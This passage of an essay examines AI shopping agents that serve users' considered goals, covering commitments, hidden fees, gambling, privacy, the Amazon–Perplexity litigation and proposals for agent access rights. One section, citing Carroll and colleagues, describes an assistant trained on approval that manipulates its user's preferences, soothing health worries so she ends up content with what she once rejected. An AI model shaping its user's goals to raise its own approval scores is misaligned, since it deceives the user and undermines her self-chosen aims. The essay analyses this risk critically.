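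An agent can't diagnose a user from purchase records, and acting on a guess can be dangerous. A heavily dependent drinker who stops suddenly can become seriously ill, so an agent that cancelled the user's alcohol orders might put them in hospital. A clinician the user has chosen should set and review this kind of limit. Being able to leave immediately normally protects users from someone who sets bad standards, but it also lets them abandon good standards during a craving. Users should still be able to leave, but only after a wait.

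Mill objected to interfering with people for their own good, so his objection doesn't apply when a purchase harms others. If Callum asked for a hidden tracker to follow a former girlfriend, the agent should refuse, however long he had reflected on it. Neither he nor any adviser could waive that rule, because it exists to protect her.

Pollution is a harder case because most polluting purchases are legal. In *Brave New World?*, Sunstein (2025) suggests that choice engines might nudge or even require consumers to take account of such harms. The 2024 manuscript version illustrates this with a cost of $100 per ton of carbon emissions. Suppose a flight costs $120 and emits half a ton more than a $150 train trip. A buyer who likes both equally would save $30 by flying, but once the agent adds $50 for the extra emissions, the train is $20 cheaper.

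Sunstein suggests that an engine could show its rankings both with and without harm to others, and it should do at least that. An agent that labels the train "best for you" when it means "best for the climate" misleads its user about whose interests it is serving. A developer that silently did this for millions of people would also be setting environmental policy without answering to voters. A carbon tax would be more open. It would include the harm in the price of the flight, so an agent working only for the buyer would take it into account.

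## How could a loyal agent still leave its user worse off?

Suppose Callum pays for an agent that earns nothing from what he buys and follows only the rules he wrote. It will still raise false alarms, and some of his commitments will fail. Other problems could take months to appear, because the agent can gradually change Callum's goals or fail to detect when they change for other reasons.

### Changing the goals it measures

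An agent's questions and suggestions can change what Callum wants, so when it asks whether he is glad of a purchase, it may have helped to create his answer. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews research showing that people often value an option more once they have chosen it, especially if they had no strong view beforehand. If Callum accepts the dumplings the agent suggests, he may like dumplings more afterwards partly because he accepted them. The agent would then count his approval as evidence that its suggestion was right.

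Training a system to raise approval can make this problem much worse. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) imagine Alice, who asks her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that and order fast food. If its training rewarded her eventual satisfaction, the assistant may have learned that soothing her health worries works better than encouraging her to eat well. Alice ends up content with an outcome that would have horrified her when she made the rule.

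A simple example shows how much depends on whose goals do the scoring. Suppose that each week Callum's agent can either leave him alone or reassure him that takeaways are harmless. He wants to save, so he scores the first week of reassurance at −10. But the reassurance works, and he scores each later week of it at +10. Being left alone always scores 0. After ten weeks, the totals are:

| Goals used for scoring | Reassure him | Leave him alone |
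|---|---|---|
| His goals at the start | −100 | 0 |
| His goals each week, as they change | +80 | 0 |
| His goals at the end | +100 | 0 |

Carroll and colleagues use a similar example, in which an AI system can turn a man into a conspiracy theorist. Forethought's guardian angel is meant to serve what its user will endorse later, which is uncomfortably close to the last row. The agent could also make Callum stricter. After a year of its comments about his deposit, he might feel guilty about Friday's curry and thank the agent for talking him out of it.

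Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of deciding whose goals count, including the three in the table. They find that each one either risks rewarding unwanted influence or makes the system too cautious. Because they used simplified models, their results don't show how often real systems behave like this.

The most cautious of the eight lets an agent act only if every version of the user who could result would like the outcome at least as much as if the agent had done nothing. Callum's agent could still move him to a cheaper electricity tariff, and it couldn't reassure him about takeaways because the Callum who wants to save would object. But it also couldn't question his late orders if some future Callum would rather be left alone, which rules out most of what he wanted the agent for.

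Kanwal and Tran would instead allow some influence but limit its size and speed. They compare a person's expected preferences with those expected under a baseline, such as an agent that intervened less. Nobody can observe Callum under both agents, but a developer could compare two randomly chosen groups of users. Suppose that users whose agents make no comments want an average of three takeaways a week in every month. Among users who get comments, the average falls to 2.9 in the first month, 2.7 in the second and 2.4 in the third. The gaps are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, which add up to 1.0. If the developer had limited the total to 0.8, it would have to tone down the comments in the third month.

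The limit doesn't separate good changes from bad ones, and some of those users may have learned to cook. Kanwal and Tran therefore add other conditions, such as that the system shouldn't make people's factual beliefs less accurate and that people should still endorse the outcome in hindsight. The condition about beliefs is the easiest to check, because the agent can tell Callum the average loss on a bet but mustn't exaggerate it. Endorsement in hindsight has the same weakness as the last row of the table, so it is useful only alongside a limit on influence. The proposal is a theoretical sketch that leaves the baseline and the limits for others to choose.

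### Goals that are out of date or were never real

An agent could avoid these incentives by always using the goals Callum had at the start, but then it might hold him to goals he has outgrown. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would come to hate the life. An agent that served his original ambition would still push him into poetry and keep him there.

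André, Carmon and colleagues (2017) worry in *Consumer Choice and Autonomy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* that systems built on past choices will encourage people to repeat them. They cite research showing that personality and tastes keep changing significantly through adulthood. The law professors Mark Bartholomew and Samuel Becher similarly warn, in The Regulatory Review's *Consumer Protection Law Was Not Built for Robot Shoppers*, that a shopping agent could become "a machine for freezing the self".

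Commitments add to the danger because the agent may hold a user to a goal he has given up. Suppose Callum decides after a year that he would rather travel than buy a flat. If he tells the agent at 11.20 one night that he no longer cares about the flat, it has good reason to suspect an excuse to order noodles. A better test is whether he says the same on two calm days a week apart. When a goal comes up for renewal, the agent should ask him what he is saving for before showing him last year's answer, so that he doesn't renew it without thinking.

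Other goals were never real. André and colleagues describe someone who watches television every night but wishes he read more. An agent that took his wish literally and bought him a £10 book every month might leave him with twelve unread books by the end of the year. He likes television, and said he wanted to read more because it sounded better.

The agent could buy Callum one book and wait until he finishes it before buying another. For goals that involve giving something up, it can look at how he feels after breaking his own rule. If he orders noodles despite his rule and regrets it the next day, the goal is probably real and he needs help keeping to it. If he breaks the rule every week and is still glad days later, the agent should ask whether he wants to drop it.

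### Getting out of practice

There is little direct evidence on whether people who delegate their shopping become worse at making decisions. The closest experiment, reported in De Haan and Linde's *‘Good Nudge Lullaby’* (2018), involved neither AI nor shopping. Participants played a game in which each choice came with a default option. According to NHH's *Default options can lead to poorer choices*, one group received good defaults for 25 rounds and chose them almost every time, while another group received random ones. The good defaults then became random too. De Haan and Linde found that people who had been given better defaults were more likely to keep following defaults, which hurt their later performance.

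The experiment shows that people can keep trusting a source after it stops deserving their trust. It doesn't show that they lost the ability to choose, because following a default that has always been good is sensible. The same misplaced trust could easily arise with a purchasing agent, since the ACES experiments found that a routine update can change which products an agent picks. Callum should therefore hear about updates and have a chance to check a few purchases afterwards.

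Bartholomew and Becher think the loss could go further. They argue that shopping teaches people to compare, be thrifty and judge claims critically, and that these habits carry over into civic life. This is plausible, but they offer no measurements. An agent could test part of this claim by occasionally giving Callum an unranked list of washing machines or phone contracts and comparing his pick with its own. If his picks got worse over a couple of years, he could then decide whether that mattered to him.

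### Being told what one will do

An agent that predicts its user well may also provoke them into defying its predictions. André and colleagues describe an experiment by Rom Schrift and co-authors, presented at a symposium in 2017. The researchers measured people's preferences and told some of them that a computer program could use these to predict their choices. Those people chose options they liked less, apparently to show that they were free to. People did not do this if they were told that the program could determine how consistent their choices were with their preferences, or if they ranked the options instead of choosing one. *What we lose when AI does our shopping* (Bartholomew, 2026) describes a similar result among people booking travel, which may come from the same research.

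André and colleagues give no figures for the size of the effect, and other evidence is mixed. Gorny, Groos and Strobel (2024), in *Do Personalized AI Predictions Change Subsequent Decision-Outcomes?*, trained an AI model on about 15,700 decisions in which people split money between themselves and a stranger. The model then predicted whether each new participant would give away up to a quarter, a quarter to a half, or more than half. Seeing the prediction did not make people significantly more likely to give an amount outside the predicted range, except for those who scored high on a measure of how strongly they resist threats to their freedom. They gave less than predicted. So the effect may exist only in certain people.

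Others may take predictions too seriously. In *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, Naito and Shirado (2026) offered people two boxes. Box A always held $1. Box B held $3 if an AI system had predicted the person would take only Box B, and nothing if it had predicted they would take both. The contents were already fixed, so taking both boxes always paid a dollar more than taking only Box B. In one study, 42–45% of people gave up the sure dollar when they believed an AI had made the prediction, compared with 15% when they were told the contents were random. No AI had predicted anything, and participants had no information about the supposed AI's accuracy.

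In another study, people played five rounds and saw the result each time. The supposed AI's accuracy rose from 51% to 59%, which Naito and Shirado describe as a self-fulfilling prophecy. But the increase came from the group for whom the AI always predicted "both". Those people were learning that Box B was empty, which is a good reason to take both boxes. More worryingly, 31% of them still gave up the dollar in the last round.

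The two reactions would lead to different mistakes. If the agent says "You always give in after a loss", one user might bet less out of spite, while another might decide there is no point in resisting. André and colleagues also suggest that people who think algorithms can predict them may use that belief as an excuse to indulge. The agent can avoid much of this through its wording. In Schrift's experiment, people reacted badly to a program that predicted them but not to one that checked their consistency. "This doesn't match the limit you set on Sunday" is therefore safer than "I knew you would ask for this."

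### What delegation takes out of shopping

So far the agent has been judged by what Callum ends up buying, but some people also value the shopping itself. Bartholomew and Becher argue in *The End of Shopping* that AI agents may improve purchases while reducing people's control over their choices and their connections with others, according to Public Citizen's *Bartholomew & Becher paper on AI shopping agents*. Bartholomew gives several examples. People look forward to a holiday they have booked, sometimes more than they enjoy the holiday. They express their values by buying fair-trade coffee, and they go round the shops with friends. A present matters partly because someone took the trouble to choose it.

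Some evidence suggests that choosing adds to enjoyment. André and colleagues cite research in which people were more satisfied with products bought for pleasure when they, rather than an expert, had chosen them. But they also cite research showing that comparing options can make people attached to the ones they reject, so choosing feels like a loss.

One reply to Bartholomew and Becher is that users can keep making the purchases they enjoy. Callum could let the agent buy washing powder and still choose his sister's birthday present himself. Bartholomew and Becher partly agree, since they want every agent to have an "off button" for buying decisions with personal, cultural or political meaning, such as gifts and boycotts. The loss of anticipation also seems avoidable, because the agent could tell Callum on Wednesday that it has booked Friday's curry.

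The reply works less well for pleasures that people don't notice until they are gone. Callum may think of the Saturday food shop as a chore and realise only later that it was when he talked to his neighbour. He also can't preserve a shopping trip with friends if they have all delegated their shopping. A trial period would help with the first problem. The agent shouldn't rely on Callum to remember the off button. After two months, it could hand back each type of purchase for a week and ask whether he wants to keep doing it himself.

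### A record of someone's weakest moments

To protect Callum, the agent has to know that he chases losses and orders food when he is tired, and which excuses he tends to believe. Ordinary shopping data already reveals some of this. The marketing professors Cui and van Esch warn that AI systems learn a buyer's weaknesses from every purchase, including "what time of day you impulse buy". An agent built around considered goals would record these weaknesses more explicitly, along with how Callum felt the next day. A lender, an insurer or a former partner in a court case might want that record. If it got out, the people with the most serious problems would be harmed most.

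Callum's consent is weak protection. A University of Sydney (2026) article about the shopping assistant Olive notes that people usually consent once, while the profiling continues, and that the privacy risks don't depend on misuse or a data breach. Even a loyal agent that shares no data can reveal information through its behaviour. If Callum's large bets always stop for exactly two hours after a loss, his bookmaker could work out the rule and send him a free-bet offer in the third hour.

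Keeping the data on Callum's device, as Forethought suggests, would mean fewer people could get at it, but it wouldn't reduce the harm if someone took his phone. The agent should also store less. The rule "No bets above £10 within two hours of a loss" reveals much less than a year's record of bets with times, moods and excuses. But if the agent deletes everything except the rule, it can't show Callum why the rule exists or notice that he no longer needs it. It could keep the details for three months and then only monthly totals, such as how many late orders he was glad of.

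Bartholomew and Becher want people to be able to move their preferences, purchase histories and agent profiles to a competing company. This would make it easier to leave a bad agent, but each move could leave another copy of the record behind. Callum could transfer his rules without his history, though the new agent would then ask him more questions for a few weeks.

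## How would sellers and markets respond?

One person's agent has to accept prices and web pages as they are. If millions of people used agents like Callum's, sellers would change both, and some of the changes would affect shoppers without agents.

### Why competition leaves hidden charges in place

Many businesses sell a main product cheaply and make their money on extras. Gabaix and Laibson (2006), in *Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets*, give the example of printers. Over a printer's life, the ink can cost ten times as much as the machine. They cite a finding that only 3% of printer owners claimed to know the cost of printing when they bought one. Their model explains why an honest rival may not win customers by exposing such charges.

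Their main example is a hotel, and the version here uses slightly different numbers. A room costs the hotel 100 to supply. Extras such as parking cost it nothing, but it charges 30 for them and leaves this out of its adverts. Half the guests are naive, meaning that they compare only room prices and then pay the 30. The other half are informed. They expect the charge and avoid it, at a cost of 10 in effort, perhaps by parking further away. Hotels compete until they make no excess profit, so

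room price = 100 − (share of naive guests × 30) = 100 − 15 = 85

A naive guest pays 115 in total. An informed guest pays 85 plus 10 in effort, or 95.

Suppose an honest hotel opens next door, charges 100 with everything included, and warns everyone about its rival's extras. Naive guests who hear the warning become informed. They can now pay 100 at the honest hotel or 95 at the old one, so they stay where they are, and the honest hotel has saved them 20 each without gaining any customers. Gabaix and Laibson call this the "curse of debiasing", and in their model it holds even if advertising is free.

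The old hotel could also charge for extras openly. Informed guests would pay up to 10, because that is what avoiding the charge costs them, so an open charge brings in 10 per guest. The hidden charge brings in 30 from half the guests, or 15 per guest on average. Hiding it is more profitable whenever

share of naive guests × 30 > 10

which means whenever more than a third of guests are naive.

### Who gains when agents protect most guests

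Suppose agents now protect 80% of the naive guests, so only 10% of all guests still pay the hidden charge. If the charge stays at 30, hotels collect an average of 3 per guest from it, and the room price rises to 97. Each remaining naive guest then pays 127 instead of 115 because other guests have agents.

Hotels might stop hiding the charge, however. If avoiding it is still as much trouble as paying 10, they earn more from an open charge of 10 than from a hidden one that averages 3. Hotels would then charge 90 for the room and 10 for the extras, and everyone would pay 100. But agents would probably also make the charge easier to avoid, for example by booking cheap parking in advance. If avoiding it became only as much trouble as paying 2, informed guests would pay no more than 2, and hotels would again earn more by hiding it.

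| Situation | Room price | Charge for extras | Informed guest's total | Naive guest's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% naive, avoiding costs 10 | 85 | 30, hidden | 95 | 115 |
| 10% naive, avoiding costs 10 | 90 | 10, open | 100 | 100 |
| 10% naive, avoiding costs 2 | 97 | 30, hidden | 99 | 127 |

Of 100 guests, the 40 whom agents newly protect save 16 each in the last row compared with the first. The 50 who already knew how to avoid the charge lose 4 each, because naive guests subsidise their rooms less. The 10 who remain naive lose 12 each. The guests as a group gain 640 − 200 − 120 = 320, all of it from reduced effort, and the hotels' profits don't change.

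An agent that makes hidden charges easy to avoid can therefore help those charges persist for everyone else. If agents cost money, the people left paying 127 may also be those who can least afford it. A legal ban on hidden fees avoids this problem because it also protects guests without agents.

### Businesses that depend on heavy users

Gambling companies also earn much of their income from a small share of customers, although mostly through frequent betting rather than hidden fees. In 2020 a House of Lords committee reported that 60% of the British industry's profits came from the 5% of gamblers who had a gambling problem or were at risk of one. Around the same time, the Gambling Commission, Britain's regulator, found that one company received 83% of its deposits from the 2% of customers in its VIP scheme.

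Suppose a bookmaker has 100 customers who lose £1,000 a week between them. Five heavy bettors lose £600 of this, and the other 95 lose about £4.20 each. If agents halved the heavy bettors' losses, the bookmaker's income would fall by 30%. To make up the difference, it would need the other 95 to lose about £7.40 each. If it worsened their odds to achieve this, many would probably bet less or leave. The bookmaker would be more likely to cut free bets, which heavy losers help to pay for. Callum would then lose some of the offers he enjoys on his £10 bets, much as the informed hotel guests lost their cheap rooms.

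But the heavy bettors who supply much of a bookmaker's income don't necessarily regret their betting. In the American betting study, they were less mistaken about their returns than light bettors were, so an agent that followed their considered goals might leave much of their betting alone. The effect on income also depends on whether heavy bettors use an agent. If only one in five did, halving those users' losses would cost the bookmaker just 6% of its income.

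### How sellers could adapt

A seller that loses business because of agents could make something the agents would recommend. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025), in *The Coasean Singularity?*, expect agents to direct spending consistently towards better-value products. Producers would then learn what people want, rather than what marketing can persuade them to buy. A restaurant near Callum might add a small £8 supper for people who work late. But it has a reason to do so only if agents take their users' considered goals into account. If agents compare only prices and ratings, the restaurant will cut the price of its noodles instead.

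Sellers can often invent a new hidden charge faster than the law can ban an old one. Gabaix and Laibson think that such fees start out hidden and high, then fall as customers learn about them, while sellers develop new ways to hide charges. Van Loo (2026), in *Consumer Agents*, discusses drip pricing, the practice of revealing fees late in the checkout, which raised spending on the ticket site StubHub by 21%. He notes that the FTC took at least fifteen years from the first good evidence of harm to write a rule against it. An agent can defeat drip pricing by adding up the full cost before it pays, so sellers would probably move their charges to things the agent can't check in advance, such as the price of repairs.

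Sellers can also design their pages for agents. Shahidi and colleagues point to a growing trade in writing web content for AI models to read. They add that agents may tell sellers a lot about their users to find a good match, which would let sellers set a different price for each person. An agent could protect its user by withholding some information. For example, Callum's agent should be able to order noodles without revealing that he is tired and would pay £5 more.

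Sellers could also reward people for shopping without an agent. Van Loo mentions hotels that gave free internet access to guests who booked directly instead of through a travel site. A delivery app could similarly offer Callum 20% off any order he places by hand, which would give him a financial incentive to get round his own rules at 11.20 at night.

### The fight over access

A seller can also refuse to deal with agents. The main legal test so far is Amazon's case against Perplexity, an AI company whose tool buys things on Amazon for its users. The dispute became public in November 2025, according to *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot* (Campbell, 2026). *Appeals Court Overturns Ban on Perplexity AI Shopping Agents on Amazon* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that a court temporarily barred the tool from Amazon in March 2026 and that the Ninth Circuit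 appeals court overturned the ban in August.

The appeals court thought Amazon was unlikely to prove that the tool had "accessed" its servers in breach of computer hacking laws, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Vacates Amazon's Block On Perplexity AI Bot*. The court held that the user, not Perplexity, accesses the site (Rijo, 2026, *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*). The judges also said that a ban "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology" (MediaPost, 2026, *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban*).

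Amazon called the tool "uniquely reckless" and asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider the ruling, according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. The court left it in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Later that month, Amazon blocked Meta's Muse from its store and returned to court, accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals judges, according to Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026).

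The ruling favors agents, but it concerned a temporary ban, so Amazon could still win the case. It also doesn't require Amazon to make its site usable by agents, and the block on Muse shows that the company is willing to keep them out by other means.

Other retailers allow some agents on agreed terms. Etsy and Walmart arranged to sell through ChatGPT in autumn 2025. Shopify, whose software runs many online shops, has set limits on agents that buy for people, according to an article that Shahidi and colleagues cite. A retailer that can choose which agents to allow will probably prefer those that bring it orders.

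Two of Van Loo's older cases suggest what could happen to an agent that discourages purchases. The app PriceZombie compared prices and told shoppers when they might save money by waiting. Amazon gave it access to a data feed, then withdrew it when it realised the app showed past prices. PriceZombie reportedly lost 90% of its revenue within days and soon closed. Unfollow Everything, a tool meant to make Facebook less addictive, let people clear their feeds with one click while keeping their friends. Facebook threatened its developer with legal action and deactivated his personal accounts.

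### Why workers and investors got help that shoppers didn't

Van Loo traces the weakness of such tools to American laws of the 1930s. A 1935 law gave workers the right to organise and choose representatives to bargain for them. The share of private-sector workers in unions rose from 14% that year to 34% in 1945. A 1934 law aimed to open stock exchanges, which had operated as private clubs, to investors' brokers, and a 1940 law required investment advisers to put their clients' interests first. Workers and investors therefore both got representatives with access to the market.

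The general ban on unfair or deceptive practices that the FTC still uses to protect consumers dates from 1938. It dealt only with the relationship between buyer and seller and didn't mention anyone who might help the buyer.

Van Loo suggests several likely reasons. Few people had such help in the 1930s. Estate agents and travel agents worked for the seller, and shops owned by their customers never took more than 1.5% of retail sales. Politicians also had urgent reasons to deal with unions and stockbrokers, since strikes disrupted the economy and many people partly blamed brokers for the 1929 crash. It also made little sense to pay someone to visit shops and compare prices to save a few cents. Doctors were an exception, because they already advised patients and could easily prescribe drugs as well.

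AI weakens the last of these reasons, because software can compare grocery prices for almost nothing. But an agent like Callum's isn't perfectly comparable to a union or broker. Brokers help trades happen, and unions usually bargain over work their members intend to do. An agent that sometimes advises against buying anything gives shops a stronger reason to keep it out.

### A right of access, and the objections

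Van Loo would give consumers' agents access by default. Businesses above a certain size would have to provide product information in a form that software can read, and share a customer's purchase history with any agent the customer chose. Consumers and agents could sue companies that obstructed them. Agents would also have legal duties, and regulators might inspect them. A seller with the best product could complain to a court or regulator if an agent recommended a worse one in return for payment.

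He would not let agents block all advertising on a platform. Callum's agent could buy from a bookmaker's site without showing him the adverts there, but under this proposal it might not be able to remove every free-bet offer when he visited the site himself.

Some would object that this goes too far because it makes companies share data they paid to collect. Van Loo replies that competition law already does something similar, as when American courts made Microsoft open parts of its software to rivals. He adds that helping agents is less intrusive than having officials police every price and web page.

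Others would say that the plan relies too much on private companies, which may exploit the people they claim to represent. Van Loo accepts this risk, which is why he wants duties and possibly inspections for them. He also points out that the present system, in which consumers get little help from anyone, is a more likely alternative than a much stronger regulator.

Another objection is that there is little evidence agents would help much. Van Loo cites an Israeli law that made supermarkets publish their prices in a form software can read. Prices fell by 4–5% within two years, though the study couldn't establish whether comparison tools were the cause. He also reports preliminary results from his own experiment, in which people spent real money on gift cards. Drip pricing made them overpay by up to about 13%. A digital assistant that offered advice and a link to a better deal cut the average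 overpayment by about half.

Van Loo argues that lawmakers in the 1930s had even less evidence when they supported unions and brokers. That is a fair defence of trying access rules, but both of his examples are about paying less, so they don't show that access would help people avoid purchases they would reject on reflection.

### What cheaper transactions might change

*The Coasean Singularity?* takes its name from the economist Ronald Coase, who argued in 1937 that the cost of using markets shapes how firms and markets are organised. Buyers have to find prices, negotiate and check that they get what they paid for. Shahidi and colleagues expect agents to make all this much cheaper, and they predict several consequences:

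- Companies would make less money from customers' mistakes, such as choosing a phone contract that doesn't match how much they use their phone.
- Adverts that contain no useful information would lose much of their value, and more websites might charge subscriptions.
- Haggling would become more common, because an agent can hold many negotiations at once and start them months earlier than a person would.
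- Sellers would customise products more, because agents could find the right version for each buyer.

Shahidi and colleagues are less sure that prices would fall. The internet mostly didn't make sellers charge the same price for the same thing, though many economists expected it to. If agents match people with products that suit them especially well, sellers may even be able to charge more. Cheap agents can also cause congestion. An employer who gets thousands of tailored job applications may find it harder to choose, and a popular restaurant could have similar trouble if every agent booked a table just in case.

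The prediction about adverts assumes better agents than those in the shopping experiments, which often bought whatever the shop put near the top. Shahidi and colleagues also expect people to adopt agents sooner where their preferences are simple. Someone selling a house cares mainly about price and speed, while a buyer may care about dozens of things. Weighing a curry with a flatmate against saving for a deposit is closer to the buyer's problem, so agents that serve considered goals may arrive later than agents that only look for bargains.

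### Can an independent agent pay its way?

Even if all these predictions are right, companies may not make money from agents that work only for their users. Shahidi and colleagues, one of whom works for Amazon, provide much of the argument for this doubt, though they don't conclude that independent agents will fail. Software costs almost nothing to copy, so competition should keep prices low. Better agents may need more computing power, which would raise prices, but Shahidi and colleagues expect the benefits of extra computing to diminish. Agents could then be free and funded by advertising, as search engines are, or bundled with phones and delivery services.

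Independent agents would also compete with the platforms' own, which Shahidi and colleagues call "bowling-shoe" agents because customers borrow them on the premises. A platform can slow outside agents down or change its website in ways that break them.

Van Loo explains how the cost of getting data can corrupt a purchasing agent. The more the agent's provider has to spend on data, the harder it is to fund the agent through subscriptions and the more tempting it is to take money from sellers. He cites a lawsuit against Honey, a tool that promises to find discount codes. The suit alleges that Honey applied worse codes in return for payments.

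People may not pay much for an agent that restrains them. The phone users who tried daily limits valued them at only about $6 a month on average, and people who don't expect to lapse would probably pay even less.

An agent with enough users would be harder for sellers to shut out. A fee dispute kept American Airlines off the travel sites Expedia and Orbitz for three months, and the airline lost an estimated $35 million to $40 million, partly because it cut its fares. But Van Loo also notes that such sites have charged commissions of 15% or more. An agent this powerful could make far more money from sellers than from its users.

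The sceptic is therefore probably right about a stand-alone company that sells restraint to the public. The idea has a better chance if someone other than the consumer pays. The Sloan Foundation, an American charity, has given Consumer Reports about $2.3 million for digital services, and access rules would let a charity do more with the same money. A bank might also include an agent with a savings account. Callum's bank would benefit if he put aside £600 a month for his flat, although it would also earn interest if he bought the noodles on a credit card and didn't pay off the balance.
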